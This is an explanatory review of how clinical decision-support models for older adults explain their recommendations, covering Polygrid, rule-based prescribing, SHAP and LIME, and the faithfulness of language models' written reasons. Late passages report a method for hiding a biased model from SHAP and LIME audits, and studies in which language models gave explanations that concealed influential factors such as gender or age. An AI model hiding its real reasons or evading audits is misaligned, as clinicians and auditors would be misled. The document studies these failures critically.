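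A bad model can also have a faithful explanation. Polygrid's default version has no constants and no inner rings. If all of a person's scores halve, the weighted areas for "good" and "poor" both fall to a quarter, so the larger one stays larger. This version can therefore respond to a polygon's shape but not its size, although the labels depend only on the total score. Its accuracy was 59.2%, about the same as always answering "poor" would have achieved, since 59 of the 100 people in the dataset had poor quality of life. Adding the constants raised accuracy to 97.8%, and using two rings of equal width instead raised it to 98.3%, but the diagrams were equally faithful in all three versions.

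The program in the opening case has a similar flaw. It has thresholds, but no constants or inner rings. If that patient's five scores were all half as high, her weighted areas would be 0.16, 0.14 and 0.09, and the program would suggest no referrals, although she would be in much worse health. The referrals in those data were artificial and few people may have such low scores, so this isn't evidence of a clinical error. But anyone who knows the formula can find the problem without testing the program on patients, which is a good argument for publishing the calculation.

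### Does the area track overall health?

De Lima and colleagues also argue that professionals will find the diagram meaningful, because the corners of the polygon are domain scores, which professionals already understand. They say the area can represent the underlying attribute, such as quality of life or intrinsic capacity, when the aim is to rank people.

The argument about area is weaker, because the area depends on the order of the axes. With four domains, the formula simplifies to

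area = ½ × (x₁ + x₃) × (x₂ + x₄)

so what matters is how evenly the total is split between the two pairs of opposite axes.

| Scores around the chart | Total | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows could be the same woman in the same health, but swapping two axes reduces the area by 44%. In the second arrangement she also appears worse off than the person in the last row, whose total is lower. The first and third people have identical areas, but they would need different care plans because one has two severe problems and the other has moderate difficulty with everything.

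The same improvement can also add different amounts of area for different patients. If patient 89's physical score rose by 0.1, the polygon's area would grow by 0.058, since the neighbouring scores are 0.630 and 0.525. The same rise would add 0.083 for patient 30 because the neighbouring scores are higher.

De Lima and colleagues prove that a person with more of the underlying attribute has a larger polygon, but the proof assumes that measurement error is negligible. Removing the error from the psychometric equation xₖ = λₖη + εₖ leaves xₖ = λₖη. Every domain score is then a fixed multiple of the same number, η, so a person who scores higher than another on one domain scores higher on all of them.

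This is a strong assumption, because it implies that everyone's polygon has the same shape and differs only in size. One patient could not have good cognition and poor mobility while another had the reverse. A single number would then be enough to plan care, so there would be little point in measuring five domains. The term ε has to cover measurement error and anything specific to one domain, such as a bad hip.

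Real data fit the claim better than the examples above suggest, because domain scores tend to rise and fall together. De Lima and colleagues compared pairs of people under every arrangement of the axes and counted how often the person with the higher total had the smaller area. This never happened in the quality-of-life data, but it happened in 0.8% of comparisons in the national survey and 6.6% among home-care patients in São Paulo. Two of those patients had totals of 1.217 and 1.117 but areas of 0.059 and 0.095, and no arrangement of the axes put their areas in the same order as their totals.

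The São Paulo data are the only data with recorded referrals, but they come from an instrument that fits the one-attribute model poorly. The claim is therefore least reliable in the data closest to practice, and a clinician shouldn't judge a patient's overall health from the size of the polygon. The poor fit doesn't make the diagram unfaithful, because Polygrid uses the areas of separate cells, which the reader can see.

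### How accurate is Polygrid?

De Lima and colleagues compared Polygrid with eight other models: two kinds of linear regression, a small neural network, four models built from decision trees, and random guessing. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the scores, such as whether mobility is below 0.4, and each result determines the next test.

The researchers used 15 datasets drawn from only three groups of people: 100 participants in courses for older adults, 718 from the national survey and 510 receiving home care. Each group's data appeared in five versions with different labels. Only one version used recorded referrals as labels, for 128 of the home-care patients. Three used published classifications, such as the quality-of-life cutoff. For the other 11, the researchers generated artificial interventions by grouping people with similar scores, on the principle that people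 with similar needs should receive similar care.

Artificial interventions are probably easier to predict than real ones, because they depend only on the scores. A real referral may also depend on what the patient wants, who can drive her to the clinic or how long the waiting list is.

The table gives the average rank of three of the nine models, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset.

| Task and measure | Polygrid | Neural network | Decision tree |
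|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing interventions: plans exactly right | 2.33 | 3.22 | 3.56 |
| Choosing interventions: Hamming loss | 2.11 | 3.56 | 4.61 |
| Ranking interventions: lists exactly right | 3.50 | 3.17 | 1.17 |
| Ranking interventions: agreement in order | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Polygrid had the best average rank on all six measures for choosing interventions or classes, including four that the table leaves out. It did especially well on the published classifications, probably because most of them depend on total scores, which polygon areas track fairly closely. But on three of the six datasets with several possible interventions per person, the neural network and two of the tree models consistently beat it. The decision tree also beat it on most of the ranking tasks.

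Polygrid did well on the recorded referrals, but they are a poor test. Of the 128 patients, 86 had the same referral, to an unspecified kind of specialist care, and four of the 11 possible referrals occurred only once. On a measure that gives rare referrals as much weight as common ones, random guessing beat the seven other competitors but not Polygrid.

The comparison also favored Polygrid in two ways. De Lima and colleagues tried 3,456 combinations of settings for each dataset and measure and kept the best, but they adjusted the competitors only to match the size of that winning version. The size limit also put random forests at a disadvantage, because they combine the answers of many trees and usually improve with more trees. The researchers set this limit to learn which model performs best at a given size, so the results can't show how much accuracy a clinic would lose by choosing Polygrid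 over a full-sized black-box model.

Polygrid probably lost to decision trees because it fixes the boundaries of its cells before using the data on who received what, while a tree chooses its cutoffs from that data. On one dataset, the tree used 43 different cutoffs that were on average 0.02 apart, and Polygrid would need 50 rings to draw boundaries that close together. De Lima and colleagues tried a version with about 24 rings based on the tree's cutoffs, which improved modestly but still lost to the tree.

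Decision trees can also be interpretable, even when the whole tree is too big to read, because the answers that led to one patient's recommendation form a short list that faithfully shows how the tree reached it. So in these cases, the loss of accuracy comes from choosing this particular diagram, not from insisting on an interpretable model.

### How many weights can a clinician read?

The opening case uses one of the smaller versions of Polygrid, with 15 weights. The most accurate version for the 128 patients with recorded referrals has 15 sectors and four rings, which makes 60 cells. Each of the 11 referrals has a weight for every cell plus a constant, for a total of 671 numbers. For the home-care patients with 22 artificial interventions, the most accurate version has 105 cells and 2,310 weights.

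De Lima and colleagues set the size limit because they believe models become harder to interpret as they grow. They say a neural network with about 2,000 weights would do poorly on interpretability, but some of their own winning versions are about as large.

Polygrid has some advantages. A clinician can look at one referral at a time, and the colours let her take in many weights at a glance. Each cell also has a position near particular domains, whereas the units in the middle of a neural network usually correspond to nothing a clinician would recognise. Still, a disc with 105 coloured cells is a lot to absorb during an appointment, and de Lima and colleagues' user study used only a simple version of the diagram and asked people to classify flowers.

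The larger versions aren't always much more accurate. On one task with six classes, the best Polygrid had 450 weights and an accuracy of 79.8%. A version with 36 weights reached 79.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap. The smaller version is the better choice for a clinic that needs readable explanations. But de Lima and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the recorded referrals, so it's unclear how much accuracy a readable version would lose there.

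### Rules as explanations

In prescribing, the calculation is often a set of rules written by people. *A Personalized Ontology-Based Decision Support System for Complex Chronic Patients* (Román-Villarán, Alvarez-Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes the Spanish system from de Lima and colleagues' review. The system gives its advice on medicines and its explanations as text.

The system stores clinical guidelines in an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relationships that a computer can reason with. An ontology might record that warfarin is an anticoagulant and that anticoagulants increase the risk of bleeding. A rule about anticoagulants then applies to warfarin automatically. *EIP on AHA Ontology for adherence*, a paper about describing how patients follow their treatment, notes that one ontology can represent several guidelines. This is useful for older patients, who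 often have several diseases, each with its own guideline.

Other prescribing tools use the STOPP/START criteria. STOPP is a published list of prescriptions that are potentially inappropriate for older people, and START is a list of treatments that doctors often fail to prescribe. For example, one STOPP criterion advises against taking benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, for four weeks or longer. A program could turn this into a rule:

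if the patient is 65 or older and has taken a benzodiazepine for at least four weeks, suggest withdrawing it

When both conditions are true, the rule "fires" and the program makes the suggestion. The explanation can name the rule and the facts that triggered it: "She is 81 and has taken diazepam since March." This is faithful because the program used that rule and those facts to make the suggestion. It's also easy to check. If the patient stopped taking diazepam in April and nobody updated her record, the clinician can see at once that the suggestion is wrong.

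But the explanation doesn't include the reason for the rule, which is that benzodiazepines can make older people drowsy and confused and increase their risk of falling. Most clinicians know this already, but they may not know the reasons behind more obscure rules, and they need those reasons to recognise exceptions. For example, some patients take clobazam, a benzodiazepine, to control epilepsy. The rule would fire for them too, although stopping the drug could cause seizures.

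Polygrid has the same limitation. Its diagram shows that a cell has a weight of 1.4, but the only reason for that weight is that it fitted past decisions. A rule from a guideline at least has authors and usually references, so a program could link to the evidence behind it.

Conflicts between rules are harder to explain. Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and has recently had a serious bleed. START recommends an anticoagulant for the atrial fibrillation, while STOPP advises against anticoagulants after such a bleed. The program may show both recommendations and leave the decision to the clinician, or it may have another rule that sets which takes priority.

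If it prints only "Avoid anticoagulants: recent serious bleeding", the reason is true and the rule did fire. The clinician still can't see that another rule recommended the opposite, or why it lost. Under de Lima and colleagues' definition this explanation is only partly faithful, because the losing rule and the order of priority are both part of the computation. A more complete explanation would be:

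- Atrial fibrillation: start an anticoagulant.
- Recent serious bleeding: avoid anticoagulants.
- The program gives priority to the rule about bleeding.

A clinician can read this in a few seconds and see exactly where she might disagree. For instance, she may know that a surgeon has since treated the cause of the bleeding. But for a patient with ten medicines and six diagnoses, a full list of rules and priorities could be far too long, and someone would have to decide what to leave out.

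Programs of this kind also usually show nothing when no rule fires. The absence of a warning could mean that a medicine is suitable, that the guidelines don't cover it, or that a diagnosis is missing from the record. A clinician can't tell which is true unless the program also reports what it checked.

### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Researchers often assume that an interpretable model must be less accurate than a black-box model. Sahakyan and Elvevåg (2026), in *From population norms to personalized trajectories*, describe a persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their program monitors older adults for cognitive decline. It first predicts a person's memory score by adding up separate contributions from inputs such as age and health. A reader can inspect each contribution as a curve. The program then adjusts the prediction as the person takes more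 tests.

Their program forecast scores more accurately than population norms or the average of the person's earlier results. It was also better than a standard linear model at distinguishing people who were getting worse from those who were stable. These alternatives are all fairly simple, so the comparisons don't show how much better, if at all, a black-box model would do.

A black-box model can also help researchers build a better interpretable one. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this with the records of 220,341 adults aged 50 or over in and around Edinburgh, of whom 8,489 had a fall or related injury within a year. The mean age was 64, so many were younger than a typical geriatric patient.

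They wanted to improve a Cox model, a standard method for predicting when an event will happen:

risk at time t = baseline risk at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the patient, and each b is a weight that the model learns. If x is 1 for people who have had a stroke and 0 for everyone else, a stroke multiplies the risk by exp(b). A clinician can therefore read each fact's effect separately, at least in the simplest version of the model.

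The hard part is deciding which facts to include and whether any need more complicated terms. Yan and Tsaftaris trained a random survival forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees to predict the time to an event. They then used SHAP, a post hoc method based on Shapley values, to estimate how much each input contributed to the forest's predictions, and turned the results into suggestions for the Cox model.

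The method they call a "recommender" advises the people who build the model. It recommends, for example, leaving out a class of medicines or letting the effect of age follow a curve. It doesn't recommend referrals or treatments, and a clinician would see only the finished Cox model.

The method removed 15 of the 59 candidate inputs. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation. It also let the effects of stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and one class of diuretics vary with age.

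The C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, improved only slightly, from 0.715 to 0.719. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among pairs of people in which one is known to have fallen before the other, the new model gives the higher risk to the person who fell first in about four more pairs per thousand. The number of parameters fell from 73 to 70.

The benefits were larger when Yan and Tsaftaris started with all 409 inputs in the records. The ordinary Cox model had 423 parameters and a C-index of 0.713, while the improved one had 129 parameters and a C-index of 0.722. Its risk estimates were also less exaggerated at the extremes. But it has nearly twice as many parameters as the smaller improved model, which has 70, and its C-index is only 0.003 higher. The smaller model seems the better choice if clinicians are going to read it.

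Even the smaller model is harder to read than an ordinary Cox model, because no single number describes the effect of a stroke when that effect varies with age. With invented weights of 1.5 for a stroke and −0.015 for each year of age in someone who has had one, a stroke would multiply the risk of a fall by 1.8 at age 60 and by 1.35 at age 80. A program could show the clinician only the figure for her patient's age, which would be faithful and easy to understand.

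Yan and Tsaftaris compared the improved model with other Cox models, so the gain of 0.004 isn't an estimate of the gap between interpretable and black-box models. Their approach has a practical advantage over showing clinicians the forest's feature attributions. If an attribution is misleading, the modeller may leave out a useful input. The Cox model's predictions on new patients will then probably get worse, and she can measure that. The clinician's explanation will still be faithful, because it comes from the Cox model's own weights.

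## What goes wrong when a second method explains a black-box model?

A black-box model's calculation is too large or opaque for a clinician to follow, so developers often add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Common kinds are Shapley values, local surrogate models and counterfactuals. Each kind describes something different about the model, so a correct explanation can mislead a clinician who mistakes one kind for another.

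### What each method calculates

Shapley values answer the question "Why does this patient's score differ from the average?" Imagine revealing the patient's inputs to the model one at a time, in random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the formula for input i out of d inputs:

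φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of inputs other than i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's average score when it has only those inputs. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order.

For d inputs, an exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) groups for each input. That is 16 for five domain scores, but about 290 quadrillion for the 59 candidate inputs in Yan and Tsaftaris's falls data. SHAP, the usual software, uses shortcuts to calculate exact values for some models, such as decision trees, and otherwise estimates the values from a sample.

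SHAP also needs replacement values for the inputs it leaves out. These usually come from a "background" set of other patients, and the choice of patients affects the explanation. For example, the invented falls-clinic program adds 0.5 for slow gait, 0.3 for five or more medicines and 0.1 for a previous fall. For a simple sum like this, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average.

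Suppose 40% of the background patients walk slowly, 60% take five or more medicines and 30% have fallen. A patient with all three risk factors scores 0.9, compared with the average of 0.41. Her slow gait, medicines and falls get values of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.07, which add up to the difference. If everyone in the background walked slowly, her slow gait would get a value of zero, even though it would still add 0.5 to her score and she would lose the referral without it.

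LIME explains a black box's prediction for one patient by building a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box for similar patients. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation.

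Suppose LIME had only the falls-clinic program's yes-or-no answers and, for simplicity, weighted all eight combinations of risk factors equally. Its coefficients would be 0.75 for slow gait and 0.25 each for the medicines and the fall. In the program's score, the medicines count three times as much as the fall, but either one is enough to get a slow walker referred, so they matter equally to the decision.

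LIME draws a new random set of copies each time, so two runs can rank the inputs differently for the same patient, as *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* points out. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that LIME is least stable for unusual patients and those close to the threshold. Clinicians probably want an explanation most for these patients.

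A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would change the output. For the same patient, one is "if she walked at normal speed, the program would not refer her", and another is "if she took fewer medicines and had never fallen", which would lower her score to 0.5. Both are true, so the software has to select one, often the one that changes fewer inputs. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) gives a clinical example: "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." The 15% is a change in the model's prediction, and treating a patient's cholesterol may not have the same effect on their actual risk.

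Shapley values can't replace counterfactuals. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a doctor sees that the SHAP values for age rise steadily among patients similar to hers. She might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if her patient were older. That conclusion is safe if the model adds up a separate contribution from each input, but in other models the predicted risk might not rise.

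### Two inputs that always agree

Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are frail, and all of the frail patients and none of the others walk slowly. A model uses only frailty, scoring frail patients 1 and everyone else 0, so the average score is 0.5. How much credit should an explanation give slow walking for a frail patient's score?

An explanation based on Shapley values depends on how the method fills in missing inputs. The conditional version averages the model's score over patients who match the known inputs. For example, if every patient who walks slowly is frail, and the model gives frail patients a score of 1, then the average is 1 once slow walking is known. The interventional version draws the missing inputs from all patients, whether or not they match.

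| Inputs revealed | Average score, conditional | Average score, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frailty | 1 | 1 |
| Slow walking | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, each order has a chance of ½, so the credit for slow walking is:

conditional: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

interventional: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Frailty gets 0.25 in the conditional version and 0.5 in the interventional one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses almost the same example to argue that conditional values are misleading, because they give credit to an input the model never uses.

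The interventional version gets the right answer, but only by scoring frail patients who walk normally and slow walkers who aren't frail. Neither exists in this clinic. That does no harm here because the model ignores walking speed. But a black-box model that uses both inputs may score such patients oddly, as in deletion tests. Suppose it gives a to the frail patient who walks normally and b to the slow walker who isn't frail, while still scoring every real patient correctly. The interventional values are then:

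frailty: 0.25 + (a − b) ÷ 4

slow walking: 0.25 − (a − b) ÷ 4

Which input gets more credit therefore depends entirely on the scores of patients who can't exist.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues object that it produces implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) suggests the choice should depend on the purpose, with interventional values for explaining a model's prediction to a loan applicant and conditional values for discovering relationships in biological data.

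By this reasoning, a clinician who wants to know what the program computed needs the interventional version. The conditional version can still help someone check for discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender uses a seemingly neutral fact as a stand-in for race. A conditional value can give race some credit even if the model never uses race directly.

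The same dilemma arises with LIME and counterfactuals. LIME usually changes inputs independently, which creates the same impossible patients. If it used only real patients, the columns for frailty and slow walking would be identical, and no linear model could separate their effects. The shortest counterfactual, "if she were not frail", describes a slow walker who isn't frail. A more realistic one would also change her walking speed, an input the model does not use.

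### Correlated inputs in geriatric data

Few real inputs are perfectly correlated, but many in geriatrics are closely related. Slow walking is part of a widely used definition of frailty, one illness can lower several domain scores, and some inputs are calculated from others.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects explanations. The study used data on 1,961 middle-aged and older adults in Mexico to predict who had a slow gait, a weak grip or poor balance. The 20 inputs included height, weight and body mass index (BMI), which is calculated from height and weight, as well as four measures of blood pressure, two of which are calculated from the other two.

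The researchers refitted their model to 1,000 resampled versions of the data and ranked the inputs by SHAP value each time. Age reliably came first. BMI ranked 12th in the original data, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from 8th to 20th. The model was a logistic regression, for which they could calculate SHAP values exactly, so sampling error in the SHAP calculation can't explain the variation.

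They also added up the SHAP values within groups, such as body measurements. A group's total doesn't depend on how SHAP divides the credit among its members. A clinician could use the total to see which area of health mattered most, but not which measurement to recheck.

Few studies of older people address these problems. *Machine Learning-Based Frailty Prediction and Classification in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a systematic review, found only two studies that used formal explanation methods such as SHAP. Another review, *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment*, found that few studies checked whether their explanations were stable.

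### How often do explanations disagree?

The best evidence on how much explanation methods disagree comes from other health data. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on each of four public datasets of 520 to 26,284 records. They compared how SHAP and LIME ranked the most important inputs for the same predictions. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, average agreement was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease.

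LIME probably caused some of the disagreement. For diabetic eye disease, its simple models matched the forest's yes-or-no answer for only 54% of patients. SHAP reproduced the forest's probabilities perfectly on all four datasets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because SHAP values for a forest add up to the right total by design. In the frailty example, 0.25 plus 0.25 and 0.5 plus 0 both give the correct total, so the check can't show which division of credit is right.

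LIME was also more sensitive to tiny random changes in the inputs. Its attributions for a patient shifted by a total of 0.042 to 0.067 on average, compared with 0.0002 to 0.013 for SHAP. Qureshi and colleagues added the same kind of noise to every input regardless of its units, so these figures don't measure how either method responds to realistic measurement errors.

SHAP's explanations can also change from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on the same models and cases, with a different sample of 100 background records each time. For a neural network on a diabetes dataset of 392 people, the top three inputs differed between runs in 30% of comparisons by more than a threshold the researchers had based on randomly perturbed rankings. The top input was steadier and stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. On a credit dataset with 45,000 records, it stayed first in only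 70%.

Recording an input differently can also change the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used census data to predict income and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of 120 people. Depending on the bands, 45–94% kept the same predicted class, but their SHAP value for age changed by more than SHAP's usual variation between runs. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, so a clinician who saw only the ranking would probably not notice. Patel also proves that the change in SHAP values is the same as if the original model had received the rounded ages, so it may be a faithful response to different data.

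Some disagreement reflects real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, that different types of model can make equivalent predictions but have different attributions. In the frailty example, a second model that read only walking speed would make identical predictions for every real patient, but its explanation should be different. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports a clinical case from the Framingham heart study in which the two main blood pressure readings were the most important inputs in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others in the same ensemble.

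Explanation methods sometimes agree. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME gave the same top three inputs: how well the heart pumps, diabetes and age. But the paper compared importance across the whole dataset, which can hide disagreement about individual patients.

People who build models know that explanation methods can disagree, but they have no standard way to resolve the disagreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered it. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A clinician who sees only one explanation has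 even less information, because she doesn't know that another method would disagree.

### Explaining a ranked list

Recommender systems add a further complication because they score several options. For a system with five domain scores and 22 interventions, a post hoc method produces 110 feature attributions per patient. Showing only the five for the top recommendation would not show how it compares with the next option.

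Shapley values can help here, because subtracting the values for one option from those for another explains the difference between their scores. In the invented program, a medication review gets 0.1 for slow gait, 0.6 for five or more medicines and 0.1 for a previous fall. With the same background patients as before, the values are:

| Risk factor | Falls clinic | Medication review | Difference |
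|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gait | 0.30 | 0.06 | +0.24 |
| Five or more medicines | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Previous fall | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.12, but the clinic leads by only 0.1 for this patient because the review leads by 0.02 for the average background patient. The last column therefore explains why the clinic does better against the review for her than for that average patient. A clinician still needs a counterfactual to learn what would reverse the order.

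The order of the recommendations may also depend on something other than their scores. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, note that recommender systems sometimes re-rank their lists to improve diversity or fairness, or for business reasons. Suppose the falls clinic has a long waiting list, so the software moves it below the medication review. Attributions for the two scores would still show why the clinic scored higher. A faithful explanation of the order would have to mention the waiting list.

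Some designers make explanations less accurate to give users more control. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), Radensky, Downey and colleagues studied software that recommends research papers and explains each recommendation with a few terms. Users can adjust the terms to change future recommendations. The most accurate explanations tend to repeat the same terms, so the software added some randomness to vary them. That may suit someone browsing for papers, but a clinician deciding on a referral needs the reasons that most influenced the recommendation.

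Radensky and colleagues also compared explanations of individual recommendations with an explanation of the whole system, in two studies of 30 computer scientists each. Seeing both kinds seemed to help users explain how the recommendations could improve, but the explanation of the whole system alone seemed better for quickly spotting mistakes. These results are tentative because none of the differences in the first study remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

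### Should clinics avoid black-box models?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm. This argument is strongest when an interpretable model is just as accurate, as in the Mexican study, where none of the eight alternatives outperformed logistic regression.

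Qureshi and colleagues' results are less favourable to Rudin's argument. Their interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up visible contributions from single inputs and pairs of inputs.

| Task | Accuracy of interpretable model | Accuracy of best black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Breast cancer | 97.7% | 97.1% |
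| Early diabetes | 97.4% | 99.4% |

The gap is one patient for breast cancer and three for early diabetes. The comparison also slightly favours the black boxes, because the table shows only the best of three. But on the caesarean dataset, which is much larger, the interpretable model made about three more errors per hundred cases. The accuracy a clinic would lose by following Rudin's advice therefore depends on the task and has to be measured.

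Interpretable models don't solve the problem of correlated inputs either. If frailty and slow walking nearly always occur together, retraining a linear model can move weight from one to the other. The new explanation will be faithful to the new weights, but a clinician may wonder why the model now gives different reasons for a patient who hasn't changed.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust and transparency people expect in decisions about individual patients. The studies of disagreement mostly support this. When SHAP and LIME rank a patient's inputs differently, the clinician has no good way to choose between them. Still, disagreement alone doesn't show that both rankings are wrong, since the two methods measure different things.

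Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's exact reasoning. They argue that such an explanation can help users understand how the model behaves, make clinicians more accurate when they work with the model, and help them justify their decisions.

The argument about understanding is sound when the explanation is accurate. A clinician who knows that normal walking speed would cancel a referral has learned something true about the program, even if she never sees its weights. Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians become more accurate. The argument about justification is the weakest. In the frailty example, one version of Shapley values would include the patient's slow walking among the reasons for the score and the other would not, and a justification shouldn't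 depend on a software setting. Attributions can at best show which facts the model used, so the case for a referral has to come from the patient's condition and the evidence that the referral helps.

Defenders also point out that post hoc methods let clinics use more accurate models, and three fewer errors per hundred cases could matter a great deal to patients. That accuracy is a reason to use the black box, but it doesn't make the explanation more reliable.

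Both sides see value in using post hoc methods to check models for errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. An auditor can average explanations over thousands of patients, compare several methods and test any suspicion. If SHAP attributes part of a score to the day of the assessment, a developer can change the day in the records and see whether the scores change. A false lead wastes some of the developer's time, but a clinician who has only a few minutes with one patient may act on it.

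Audits that rely on LIME or SHAP can fail if the developer wants to hide something. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a biased model can have harmless-looking explanations from both methods. Both methods test the model on invented cases, some of which are unrealistic. A developer can build a model that makes biased predictions for realistic cases and harmless predictions for unrealistic ones, and the explanations will mostly reflect the harmless predictions. A hospital that is unsure about a supplier should therefore also compare the software's recommendations for different groups of real patients.

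## Are a language model's written reasons its real reasons?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. SHAP and LIME produce numbers, but a language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, which a clinician can easily mistake for an account of the calculation behind it. The criterion for whether those sentences are faithful depends on what the model is used for.

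| What the language model does | What a faithful explanation must report |
|---|---|
| Recommends a referral and gives reasons | The facts that influenced its own answer |
| Puts another recommender's output into words | The other program's calculation, with nothing added |
| Cites guidelines that the software has retrieved | The guidelines that influenced the answer |

When the language model makes the recommendation itself, it writes the reasons word by word, as it does the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, repeats an earlier argument that this process has no access to how the model reached its prediction. The reasons may still be right, but nobody can check them against a readable calculation, as they can with Polygrid's diagram. Researchers instead have to change the input and see what happens to the answer.

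### Changing only the patient's age

Suppose a hospital gives a language model this record: "Aged 84. Walks slowly. Fell in March." The hospital asks whether to refer the patient to a falls clinic. Because the model's answers vary, the hospital asks 100 times, and the model recommends the clinic 90 times. The explanations mention the slow walking and the fall but never the patient's age.

A researcher now changes the patient's age from 84 to 64, leaves the rest of the record alone and asks another 100 times. The model recommends the clinic only 40 times. Her age affects the recommendation, so explanations that never mention it are unfaithful, whether or not age is a good reason for a referral.

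The test can also expose the opposite error, where the explanations cite a fact that made almost no difference. If the researcher restores her age and deletes the fall, which the explanations cite, the model still recommends the clinic in 88 runs.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a score. They first measure how far a change shifts the model's answers:

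effect = sum over answers of p_new × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are an answer's probability before and after the change. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For the patient's age, it is

0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 0.75

| Change to the record | Referrals in 100 runs | Effect | Explanations that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | | |
| Age 64 instead of 84 | 40 | 0.75 | 0% |
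| Normal gait instead of slow | 60 | 0.31 | 90% |
| No previous fall | 88 | 0.002 | 100% |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the last two columns. A score near 1 means the explanations cite influential facts often and unimportant ones rarely. This model scores −0.95. A correlation based on three facts is unreliable, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information from many questions.

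The edit has to keep the record consistent. If the record also gives the patient's birth year as 1942, changing only her stated age creates a contradiction, which may itself change the answer. Someone also has to decide whether a phrase like "frail elderly woman" counts as mentioning her age.

### From social bias to medical questions

Matton and colleagues describe work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) as one of the first demonstrations of the problem. Turpin and colleagues gave language models ambiguous questions about two people, with weak evidence that could favour either. The models sometimes made a socially biased choice and cited that evidence as the reason.

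In a similar example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

They then tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, each about an imaginary patient, and collected 50 responses to every version of a question. Here they removed facts instead of changing them, because it is hard to say how a slightly different test result should change the answer. The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty is large (GPT-4o's interval runs from 0.05 to 0.65), so the order of the models means little.

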